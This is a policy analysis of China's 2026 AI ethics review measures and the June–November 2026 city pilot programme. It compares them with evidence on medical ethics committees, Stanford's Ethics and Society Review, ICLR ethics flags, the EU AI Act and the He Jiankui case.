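Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the innovation department at China's planning commission, spoke at a commission press conference on 3 November 2026. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that China would speed up work on a basic, comprehensive AI law and still had no dedicated national law on the subject. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), an automated summary of news reports, says the planned legislation would cover data, computing power, algorithms and key applications. It mentions safety standards from development to deployment but no timetable.

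A law could fill the main gap by setting a fine for starting a risky project without a review. It could also set a larger fine for listed projects, protect employees who report violations, and turn expert re-examination into a formal permit, which the ten bodies had no power to create. But lawmakers might include only a general sentence about ethics, as they did in the Cybersecurity Law, and companies would then face much the same penalties as now.

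The ministries could act sooner by reissuing the measures as a departmental rule, through a ministerial order. They could then probably add warnings and modest fines. These fines would hardly worry a large developer, but skipping the review would at least become an offence with its own penalty.

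## How cities tried the rules out in 2026

On 9 May 2026, five weeks after publishing the measures, MIIT issued a notice on a pilot programme for AI ethics review. The programme is meant to put the measures into practice in some cities first, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务先导计划启动* (2026). The measures were already in force across mainland China, so companies outside the pilot cities had the same duties but less help in meeting them.

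The programme covers provinces that contain a national pilot zone for AI, an area where MIIT supports the trial use of AI in industry. MIIT had approved 11 zones by late 2022, in 10 provinces and provincial-level cities. SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* reports that each province's authorities nominate one or two cities. If MIIT has added no zones since then, 10 to 20 cities could take part. The provinces had to submit their plans by 20 May, 11 days after the notice. The programme ran from 1 June to 30 November.

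The notice sets four tasks:

- provinces write more detailed review rules, and cities get their departments to work together
- institutions set up ethics committees, and local authorities explore opening service centres
- cities carry out trial reviews, provinces organise expert re-examinations, and the participants turn what works into standards
- the authorities build a three-level network to share information, report risks and give early warnings

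The three levels are presumably the ministry, the provinces and the cities. Such a network could spread news of problems faster than the annual reports that committees must submit. If a hospital found that a diagnostic program failed on a new type of scanner, for example, hospitals in other provinces could hear about it within days.

MIIT checks progress every month. At the end, the cities submit summary reports for evaluation, and the regions that do best receive publicity, favourable policies and funding. This gives officials a reason to take the work seriously, but also to report large numbers of easy reviews. A city might improve the system more by refusing a prominent local company's project than by approving 200 harmless programs, but it might also have less to report.

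### Who has to meet the targets

Few of the targets come with numbers, and they apply to different levels of government.

| Target in SESEC's account | Who has to meet it |
|---|---|
| At least three expert re-examinations | Provincial authorities |
| Trial reviews of AI projects, with no minimum number | Cities |
| Trial certification of ethics management systems | Cities |
| More than five standards | The whole programme, with contributions organised by cities |
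| A database of ethics risk cases | The whole programme |
| Technical tools and model applications | The whole programme |

A city can therefore complete the programme without writing a standard or opening a service centre. Xinhua describes the task only as "exploring" the construction of service centres. The target for re-examinations is firmer, probably three in each province, although SESEC's wording could also mean three in total.

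Three cases are too few to judge how well a province's committees work. Suppose experts would overturn one initial approval in five. Three re-examinations would still all confirm the committees' decisions about 51% of the time (0.8³), so three confirmations would be weak evidence that the committees were doing well. If ten provinces each held three re-examinations and pooled the results, the chance of 30 confirmations would be about 0.1%. The pooled figure would still be misleading if provinces picked their easiest cases.

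The cases provinces choose should also show how they interpret the exemption in Article 26. If they think filing with the internet regulator exempts most chatbots and recommendation systems, they will have to find their three cases elsewhere, for example among driverless vehicles and surgical robots. If a province re-examines an ordinary public chatbot, that would suggest it reads the exemption more narrowly. MIIT plans to use the results when it updates the re-examination list, so a few early cases could influence which later projects need outside experts.

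The programme was too short to test follow-up reviews properly. A listed project approved on the first day, 1 June, would not need its first follow-up until 1 December, the day after the programme ended. Other projects can wait a year for theirs. Unless committees chose shorter intervals, the cities could learn how reviewers judge plans but not whether teams keep their promises. It was also early to turn "proven" practices into standards, since nobody would have used them for more than six months.

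### Cities, local rules and service centres

It is unclear which cities took part and how many projects they reviewed, changed or refused. SESEC and Xinhua describe the plans. On 26 August, almost halfway through the programme, MIIT's vice minister Xin Guobin told a press conference that the ministry was organising trials in several cities. The reports of the event in 成都商报 (*工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查与服务实践*, 2026) and 新京报 include no city names or figures from him. Results would most likely be in the cities' summary reports, which were due after the programme ended.

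Beijing was at least eligible. It has a pilot zone, according to 北京市科学技术委员会's *北京市加快建设具有全球影响力的人工智能创新策源地实施方案（2023-2025年）（征求意见稿）*, a draft plan for the city's AI industry. The draft also mentions Beijing's "new-generation AI innovation and development experimental zone", which belongs to a different national scheme with a similar name. Belonging to that scheme doesn't show that a city could join the ethics programme.

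Several cities had local ethics rules before the programme began, so those rules are not results of it. In November 2024, Shenzhen issued *深圳市关于加强科技伦理治理的实施方案* (2024), a plan for research ethics in all sciences. It set up a coordination body for major ethical questions, an expert committee to advise that body, and an office in the city's science and technology innovation bureau. If Shenzhen joined the pilot, this office would have to work with officials who answer to the industry ministry (MIIT), because the programme comes from that ministry. The notice's call for coordination between departments addresses this kind of overlap.

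Chongqing's review guide of December 2024 lists the management, development, supply and use of AI among the activities that need an ethics review, while the national measures cover research, development and "other activities". A hospital in Chongqing that only uses a finished diagnostic program may therefore need a review that a hospital elsewhere could avoid.

In late 2024, Beijing also published draft rules on research ethics, *关于加强科技伦理治理的实施办法（征求意见稿）*, which propose exploring ways for the public to take part in ethics governance. For AI, that could mean asking job applicants to comment on a ranking program before a committee approves it. The national rules don't require such consultation.

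Provinces could use the pilot's task of refining provincial rules to fill other gaps. They could specify who rules on the Article 26 exemption, set a deadline for accepting applications, or require applicants to consider foreseeable misuse. A province that merely copied the national text would formally complete the task but leave these gaps unfilled.

As of 20 August, more than two months after the trials began, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, was still preparing a service centre to review AI projects and advise companies, according to MLex's *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center as oversight expands* (2026). Bi Chunli, deputy head of CAICT's research centre on technology ethics, said in a presentation that work on the service centre would speed up in the second half of 2026.

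CAICT would bring useful expertise, since it already studies AI risks and the companies that create them. But its closeness to MIIT could make independent review harder. MIIT wants the AI industry to grow, and a centre tied to the ministry may hesitate to refuse a project the ministry supports. If the centre published its refusal rate and the reasons for its decisions, leaving out trade secrets, outsiders could judge whether this happens.

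### Standards, tools, training and certification

The second chapter of the measures (Articles 4 to 8) promises help to institutions that must carry out reviews. It sets no deadlines or budgets, so the pilot programme is the first indication of what that help might look like.

Article 4 calls for ethics standards at four levels: international, national, industry and group. Group standards come from associations and are usually the quickest to produce. A national standard often takes more than a year, so any standards finished within the programme's six months would probably be group standards. The pilot's standards are to cover subjects such as assessing ethical risks and setting up committees, and cities have to organise companies and other innovators to help draft and test them. Meanwhile, reviewers refer to existing guides on risk assessment and generative AI. The nearly 200 AI standards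 that Xin mentioned in August cover the whole AI sector, not just ethics.

Companies can help write the standards for judging their own products. Their engineers know which tests are practical, but the companies have an interest in tests that their products already pass. A standard for hiring software might require equal scores for pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex, and ignore the harder problem of how the software scores gaps in employment. Including workers' groups or discrimination researchers in the drafting would make such an omission less likely.

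Article 5 provides for services such as risk monitoring, testing, certification and advice. MIIT's notice also provides for a national network to monitor ethical risks and support the pilot cities. The programme's database of risk cases could be one of its most useful results. A committee reviewing its first companion robot could look up what went wrong with earlier ones, which tests missed the problem and what fixed it. But companies may be reluctant to contribute cases that could reveal trade secrets or prompt an investigation. Removing names would help, although experts can often recognise a well-known product from its description.

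Article 6 encourages shared datasets and auditing tools, as well as research on review methods and risk assessments based on particular uses. A language model that is harmless in a warehouse can be dangerous in a clinic. In Geopolitechs' translation, the article promotes open data but also protects intellectual property in review technology, and these aims may conflict. If a company keeps its bias test secret, committees that use it may be unable to check it.

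The most developed example of such a tool is Mirror, or *Yijian*, a program from Fudan University in Shanghai. Fudan released the second version in July 2026. Fudan University's *Ethics Review Agent System "Mirror" 2.0 Debuts at WAIC 2026* (2026) presents its work on medical AI as a response to the new measures. The developers trained a language model on guidelines, rules and feedback from experts. Mirror reads an application, checks for missing documents, identifies ethical risks, matches them to the relevant rules and drafts a report. It can also answer questions during the review. Institutions can run it on their own computers, which helps keep patients' records and unpublished research confidential.

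The first version, released in 2025, mainly covered basic research. Mirror 2.0 adds six areas, but the developers have calibrated its rules only for basic research and medical AI. They are still building up the rules for the other five new areas, which include organ transplants and medical devices. A committee reviewing the job-ranking program could use Mirror to find missing papers, but would have less reason to trust its output on discrimination in hiring.

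Mirror is in use at Fudan and at a national base for medical AI led by the university's affiliated Zhongshan Hospital, which also helped to calibrate and validate the software. Fudan's announcement gives no error rates and doesn't connect Mirror with the pilot programme. A convincing test would need applications from other institutions. For example, researchers could plant one serious fault in each of 100 applications and mix them with 100 sound ones. They could then compare how many faults Mirror and experienced reviewers find, and how many false alarms each raises.

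Fudan says Mirror assists committees and does not replace them. A busy reviewer may still stop looking for problems that the software hasn't flagged. A committee could reduce this risk by having its members write down their own concerns before they see Mirror's report. An applicant with access to the software could also rewrite a risk assessment until the warnings disappeared, without making the project any safer.

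Article 7 relies mainly on scientific societies and the media for public education, while Article 8 supports courses, professional training and exchanges of staff. Under the pilot notice, the organisers will write teaching materials and hold regular "ethics classes". These could help new committee members who understand software or ethics but not both. The best training would probably use real applications, because a reviewer can know the six criteria without knowing how much evidence to demand.

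Under Article 9, which is just outside the second chapter, qualified bodies may certify that an institution has a working system for managing AI ethics, and the pilot cities are to try this out. For the job-ranking company, a certifier might check that the committee meets, that members with conflicts of interest withdraw and that the company keeps its logs. The certificate would not mean that the program treats women fairly, because a company can follow every procedure and still approve a bad product. Customers could easily miss this if the company advertised the certificate.

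### Figures that would show an effect

The cities' reports would be more informative if they included the numbers of new committees, centres and courses, although these figures would not show whether the reviews made AI projects safer.

| Figure | What it could reveal | Why it might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Projects changed or refused, with reasons | Whether reviewers influence projects | Correcting a date counts the same as removing a danger |
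| Initial approvals overturned by experts | Whether committees are too lenient | Provinces may choose easy cases |
| Share of eligible projects that applied | Whether teams avoid review | Authorities have to look for projects that nobody submitted |
| Time from application to decision | What the review costs applicants | A fast review may be a careless one |
| Incidents in reviewed and similar unreviewed projects | Whether the review prevents harm | Riskier projects are more likely to get a review |

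The share of eligible projects that apply for review is particularly important. For example, if 500 AI projects in a city need review, 50 apply, and the committees improve 20, they can report that they improved 40% of the projects they reviewed, even though those 20 are only 4% of the projects that needed review. Officials could estimate how many projects need review by asking a random sample of local companies what AI they are developing.

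Cities could also compare their committees directly by sending all of them the same 20 applications, some with serious faults. If one committee approved 18 and another only eight, the outcome would depend heavily on where a company applied. Provinces would benefit from knowing this before they rely on one another's decisions. The test would also be fairly cheap and, unlike a comparison of incidents, could be finished within six months.

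### The August statement and the international plan

In August, Xin presented the city trials, the new standards and an international plan as three achievements in AI governance. 成都商报 reported that he also said MIIT would promote standards on safety and ethics during the 2026–2030 five-year plan and share information about AI safety risks. These aims continue parts of the pilot, but his reported remarks included no date for extending the trials to other cities.

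The International AI Ethics Governance Action Plan came out on 17 July at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. MIIT and other parties guided its release, according to Xinhua's *《国际人工智能伦理治理行动计划》发布* (2026). The plan places itself within the United Nations' Pact for the Future and the attached Global Digital Compact. It covers ethics throughout an AI system's life cycle, risk classification, flexible governance, cooperation among supply-chain companies, and public awareness. It calls on countries to act according to their own circumstances, so it invites them to cooperate but does not bind them.

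MIIT intends to carry out the plan with international organisations, focusing on helping developing countries build their ability to govern AI. It also wants to encourage developers to share open-source tools for explaining models, protecting privacy and correcting bias. Other aims include teaching technology ethics in schools, protecting vulnerable groups such as children and disabled people, and clarifying which company in a supply chain is responsible for what, which the 2026 Measures leave vague.

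Mirror might become part of this effort. Wang Guoyu, who leads the Fudan team, told CCTV in *伦理协同规则 中国人工智能治理走在最前沿* (2026) that she hoped the software could support AI ethics reviews in the global South. A country with few specialists could benefit from a program that finds missing documents and obvious risks. But Mirror's rules and expert feedback come from China, so a reviewer in Kenya, for example, would need to adapt them to Kenyan law and hospitals. Institutions can change the software's rules, but doing this well requires some of the expertise that is in short supply.

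China was offering its approach abroad less than seven weeks after the city trials began, before they could have produced much evidence. Xin said in August that many countries had responded positively to the plan, but the two newspaper reports of his remarks name none of them. Other governments considering a similar review system would learn more from the pilot cities' results, especially which projects reviewers stopped or changed and which problems they missed.

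## What earlier systems of ethics review have achieved

The 2026 Measures apply medicine's method of ethics review to AI. The pilot cities had only six months to try it, but medical committees have used it for decades, and researchers have studied the results.

### The same study before different committees

A study should get much the same treatment from any ethics committee its researchers apply to. To test whether this happens, Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016), in *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, sent the same plan to 12 British committees without telling the members that others were reading it. The trial would compare two common ways of feeding premature babies around blood transfusions, and babies would take part unless their parents objected. Nine committees approved the plan, and three refused because they considered this kind of consent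 invalid.

Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, compared this test with two exercises by the authority that coordinates England's research ethics committees. One exercise used a study of Chinese herbal medicine for urinary infections, and the other used a study of a protective box for babies who sleep beside their parents.

| Study | Committees | Approved or asked for changes | Refused | Chance that two committees disagree |
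|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding premature babies | 12 | 9 | 3 | 41% |
| Herbal medicine | 15 | 9 | 6 | 51% |
| Sleep box | 20 | 15 | 5 | 39% |

The last column shows the share of all possible pairs of committees in which one refused the study and the other did not. For the herbal medicine study, this was 54 of 105 pairs.

The committees' concerns varied even more than their decisions. The 15 committees that read the herbal medicine study raised 130 different points, but only eight of those points came from more than half of the committees. The minutes often did not show why one committee refused the study when another only asked for changes.

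Routine applications probably cause less disagreement than these exercises did, because the trial with premature babies deliberately included a disputed form of consent, and the committees in the other two exercises could not question the researchers. But these committees had trained staff, common forms and a national list of points to consider. China's new AI committees have six criteria with no pass marks, so their decisions will probably vary at least as much. If they do, a company that one service centre refuses would have a good chance of approval at another.

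Committees can also agree and still miss a technical fault. Shum, Hey and colleagues (2024), in *Flying Blind*, searched the guidance that 35 American institutions give their review boards for words connected with 15 aspects of scientific quality. Only 53% of the institutions mentioned ways to reduce bias, such as hiding from patients which treatment they receive, and 10% mentioned controlling for confounders, outside factors that distort a result. A board with a good statistician may not need written guidance, but many AI committees will have nobody used to looking for such faults. They might not notice, for example, that a program for ranking job applicants seemed to improve hiring only because the company tested it in the branch with the best applicants.

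### Delay

Timmers, van Dijck and colleagues (2020), in *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol*, followed a study that only observed patients with brain injuries through ethics review for 66 hospitals in 18 European countries. No committee refused it, but the median time from submission to final approval was 114 days. The fastest approvals, in Serbia and Romania, took one day, and the slowest, in Britain, took 535 days.

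The time taken depended heavily on how the committees divided the work. In countries where one central approval covered every hospital, the median was 98 days. It was 104 days where the other hospitals only checked whether the study was feasible locally, and 189 where they reviewed the whole plan again. These countries differ in other ways too, but the figures support Liu Junrong's proposal that partner hospitals in China do a simplified review after a full meeting at the lead hospital.

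In a survey, *Ethics review of multi-centre trials in India*, only 21% of researchers and 31% of committee members supported keeping full reviews at every site. Regional or national committees, which resemble China's service centres, also had little support, from 22% of researchers and 16% of committee members. More respondents preferred to designate one existing committee or hold a joint review.

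Joshua Pearce, a Canadian professor who wants patients to have more power over trials, argues that review boards' delays cause more deaths than the boards prevent. His critic Min-Fu Tsan objected that Pearce had no data showing that reviews delay trials, and that the United States had already solved the problem by requiring a single board for federally funded studies at several sites. In *Responses to Commentaries on "Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It"*, Pearce (2026) cites a study in which the median time from the opening call to a central board's approval was 216 days, and a project that cut a board's turnaround from 63 days to 18.8.

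Pearce makes the stronger case about delay. His claim about deaths is much harder to support, because it requires a reliable estimate of the harm that boards prevent.

### The missing evidence on harm

*A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) found 198 studies of ethics review published between 1979 and 2014. None was a controlled trial. Sixteen discussed the quality or effectiveness of review boards' decisions, but none defined these terms in a measurable way. Most of the studies (147) examined administration. Only seven examined research participants, whom the boards exist to protect.

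*Institutional Review Board Assessment* points out that a direct test of ethics review would need a comparison group of people in unreviewed research. Studying what happens without one board would not provide that comparison, because researchers would still be working in a system that expects review and would probably avoid proposing the worst studies. The University of Pennsylvania's *The Problem* adds that harm that happened is easier to document than harm that a board prevented.

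The two American agencies that oversee ethics review boards check whether the boards follow the rules but have never assessed how well the boards protect people, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The agencies oversee about 2,300 boards. One aims for three or four routine inspections a year, and the other averaged 133 a year between 2010 and 2021. At that combined pace, inspecting every board once would take about 17 years. The health department consulted experts in 2023 and 2024 on how to measure effectiveness. GAO accepted this as enough to close its recommendation, although the department had adopted no new measure.

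The same report shows that independent American boards, which do not belong to the institutions doing the research, handled 25% of the research on certain new drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021. Yet they made up less than 5% of the boards that the drug regulator selected for inspection in the years it later examined. The regulator now plans to inspect each of them at least every five years. Chinese provinces could avoid a similar gap by choosing which service centres to inspect according to how many projects each one reviews.

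Medical review may work despite the lack of proof. Reviewers of the European brain injury study asked about consent, blood samples and data security, and such questions may well have protected patients. But nobody can say how much harm China should expect to prevent by copying medical review.

### The gene-edited babies

China's best-known failure of ethics review involved a document that was probably false. In November 2018, He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had altered when they were embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried. Chen, Ma and colleagues report in *Making sense of it all* (2021) that his team had recruited eight couples and that doctors could have prevented infection by safer means, such as washing the father's sperm.

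He Jiankui wrote that a private hospital's ethics committee had approved the study in March 2017 after a full discussion of its risks and benefits. According to *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection*, the hospital denied reviewing the study and said the signatures were forged. Investigators from Guangdong province also concluded that He had forged the ethics papers. Even if He's account were true, the system would have failed, because a committee would have approved an experiment that national guidelines ruled out.

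He Jiankui's forged ethics approval worked because nobody with the power to stop the experiment checked it in time, although he had told many fellow scientists what he intended to do. The national register of approvals for listed research should now make forgery harder. But registration depends on the institution, and a team that hides its work will not register it. For AI, a cloud company or an app store could ask for proof of approval, but it would need access to the register to check that the proof was genuine.

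In December 2019, a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. Neither he nor his two convicted collaborators had the necessary qualifications. Prosecutors could not bring an equivalent charge against someone who trained a dangerous model without a review, because AI developers do not need a licence.

Chen and colleagues argue that the reforms after the He Jiankui case left its deeper causes largely in place. He Jiankui had received generous state support, and the People's Daily website at first celebrated the births of the gene-edited babies as a historic breakthrough. AI developers in China face similar pressure to be first, and expert panels must consider the needs of technological development when they re-examine a project.

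### The 2023 Measures in practice

The 2023 Measures changed the medical rules to suit institutions with less experience. 周维佳 and colleagues explain that a medical committee needed the votes of more than half of all its members, whereas the 2023 Measures require two-thirds of those present. A committee of 15 therefore needs eight votes for approval under the medical rule, but can need as few as four under the 2023 Measures if only five members attend. This makes it easier for a new committee to reach decisions, but it also lets a small group decide for the whole committee.

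Provinces began building the second layer of review, re-examination by experts, fairly quickly. By early 2024, Sichuan was recruiting experts, and Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Zhejiang and Jiangsu had started similar work. 周维佳 and colleagues expected the main difficulty to be finding the projects that need re-examination. They thought it unrealistic to rely on researchers and institutions to report them, since some avoid review and others are badly managed. They also expected panels to apply different standards.

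Most companies working on AI had no ethics committee when 周维佳 and colleagues wrote in 2024. China has about 504,000 officially recognised high-tech companies, according to *创新主体科技伦理治理能力建设* (夏婷, 王黎琦 and 葛海涛, 2026), so even if only one in 100 needed a committee, that would mean about 5,000 committees.

### Stanford's review of AI proposals

Medical boards have another limitation as a model for AI. Under American rules, they should consider risks to the people in a study but not the long-range effects of applying its results. A board could therefore approve a face-recognition experiment because the volunteers were safe, without considering how police might use the software.

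Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review applied to researchers seeking money from one of the university's AI funding programmes. They had to describe the risks to society, to particular groups and to the wider world, and explain how their design would reduce these risks. At least two academics read each proposal that the programme wanted to fund, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. The programme released no money until the review was complete.

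In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021, *ESR*). It sent back all six large proposals and ten of the 35 smaller ones for further work, and eventually supported every proposal. In a survey of the teams with smaller grants, 58% of respondents thought the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again.

Some of the changes were concrete. After the panel asked whether schools might use a planned AI tutor to replace teachers, the team promised to design it for classrooms with a teacher present. Other changes were weaker. A team developing a sensor to detect stress at work promised to explain its privacy features in every paper, which might influence other researchers but would not stop an employer from using the sensor to monitor staff.

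In their application forms, early applicants often named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, so the panel began to require specific ways of reducing it. Chinese committees could require the same.

The survey results are encouraging, but the evidence is limited. Twelve of the 35 teams did not answer, some researchers had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review, and there was no comparison group. The people who designed the review also wrote the evaluation. It covered researchers' opinions soon after the review, but not whether they kept their promises or whether anyone was better off.

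Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) point out in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* that research funders' questions about a project's impact tend to emphasise public benefit, which gives applicants little reason to mention possible harm.

### Ethics flags at AI conferences

Many AI researchers encounter ethics review only when they submit a finished paper to a conference. Reviewers at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest in machine learning, flagged 107 submissions for ethical concerns in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026.

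*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) found 446 later versions of flagged papers that the conference had rejected or the authors had withdrawn. In 217 of these, the authors had made no visible change in response to the concern. In another 153, they had mainly changed the wording, for example by adding a paragraph about possible harm. In the remaining 76, or 17%, they had changed the research itself or how they handled it, for instance by removing personal details from the data or adding safety tests.

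One reason, according to a separate reading of 25 cases, may be that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped the concessions after the paper was rejected. The next conference might never learn of the concern, especially since usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised it.

The 17% is an imprecise measure of the flags' effect. Some concerns may have been mistaken, and some authors may have changed their methods for other reasons. The figure also excludes projects that authors abandoned because of a flag and papers that the conference accepted after changes. Still, it is strong evidence that a comment on a finished paper rarely leads to new research methods.

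Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier flags when they submit a paper elsewhere. A similar rule would help in China, where the measures do not require applicants to tell a service centre about an earlier refusal. A province could add this requirement to its detailed rules with little effort.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU regulates AI mainly according to its use. Article 2 of the AI Act exempts systems made only for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a product goes on sale or into use, but not tests in real-world conditions. The strictest duties for permitted systems apply to uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as recruitment.

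An EU amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These products already need safety checks under other EU laws.

The job-ranking program shows how the two systems differ.

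| | China's 2026 Measures | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Why the rules apply | The project may pose ethical risks | Recruitment is a high-risk use |
| When the company must comply | Before development starts | Before the program goes on sale or into use |
| Who checks the program beforehand | The company's ethics committee or a service centre | The company that developed it |
| Misuse | Applicants need to assess only expected applications | The developer must also assess reasonably foreseeable misuse |
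| Largest fine | None in the measures themselves | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The Act still influences development, because a company that wants to sell a recruitment program in 2028 has to design it to meet the requirements. But a university that builds a model only to study political persuasion is exempt in the EU, whereas in China the project would probably need an expert re-examination. A hospital that buys a finished diagnostic program would probably need no ethics review under the Chinese measures, but the EU places duties on organisations that use high-risk systems as well as on those that develop them.

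周维佳 and colleagues note that the EU, like Britain and the United States, has bodies that review ethically risky research directly and use the result when deciding whether to fund it. Companies that pay for their own research can avoid this kind of review, whereas the Chinese review also applies to them.

### Reviewing early or waiting

The best argument for early review is that changes are easier before a team has collected its data and built its system. If a reviewer notices in the first week that a hiring model will learn from prejudiced decisions, the team can choose other data. A year later, following the same advice might mean starting again, so the company will have a strong reason to ignore it.

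The evidence is consistent with the argument that early review works better, but doesn't prove it. At Stanford, 58% of the researchers who responded reported that review had influenced their design, while at ICLR only 17% of the later papers showed a real change. But the Stanford figure is based on researchers' own opinions, and the ICLR figure on a comparison of papers. Stanford's panel could also delay funding, whereas ICLR's reviewers had no power over a paper once it was rejected. Early review may have worked better because of its timing, the panel's power over funding, or both. A funder could test the effect of timing by giving the same kind of panel the same power at different stages of similar projects.

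The best argument for waiting is that nobody yet knows how people will use the technology, so reviewers may spend weeks on dangers that never appear and miss real ones. The problem is worse for general-purpose models because other companies choose many of the uses after release. The EU's approach avoids some of this guesswork. A recruitment program, for example, has known users, and the people it could harm can be identified.

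There is less evidence on this side. At Stanford, both researchers and reviewers named plausible dangers early. The stress-sensor team itself mentioned oppressive employers as a risk, and the panel warned that the AI tutor might concentrate on the students who were easiest to retain. But the evaluation did not follow the projects long enough to show which dangers became real. A research team can also promise little about a product that somebody else may sell, as the sensor project shows.

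Waiting is also risky, because some harm can happen before a product reaches the market. He Jiankui's experiment caused harm during the research itself, and an AI agent could do so inside a laboratory. Early review can catch such cases, but reviewers then have to return to a project as its uses become clearer. The Chinese measures provide for follow-up reviews, but 周维佳 and colleagues found in 2024 that institutions concentrated on the initial review and neglected the follow-up.
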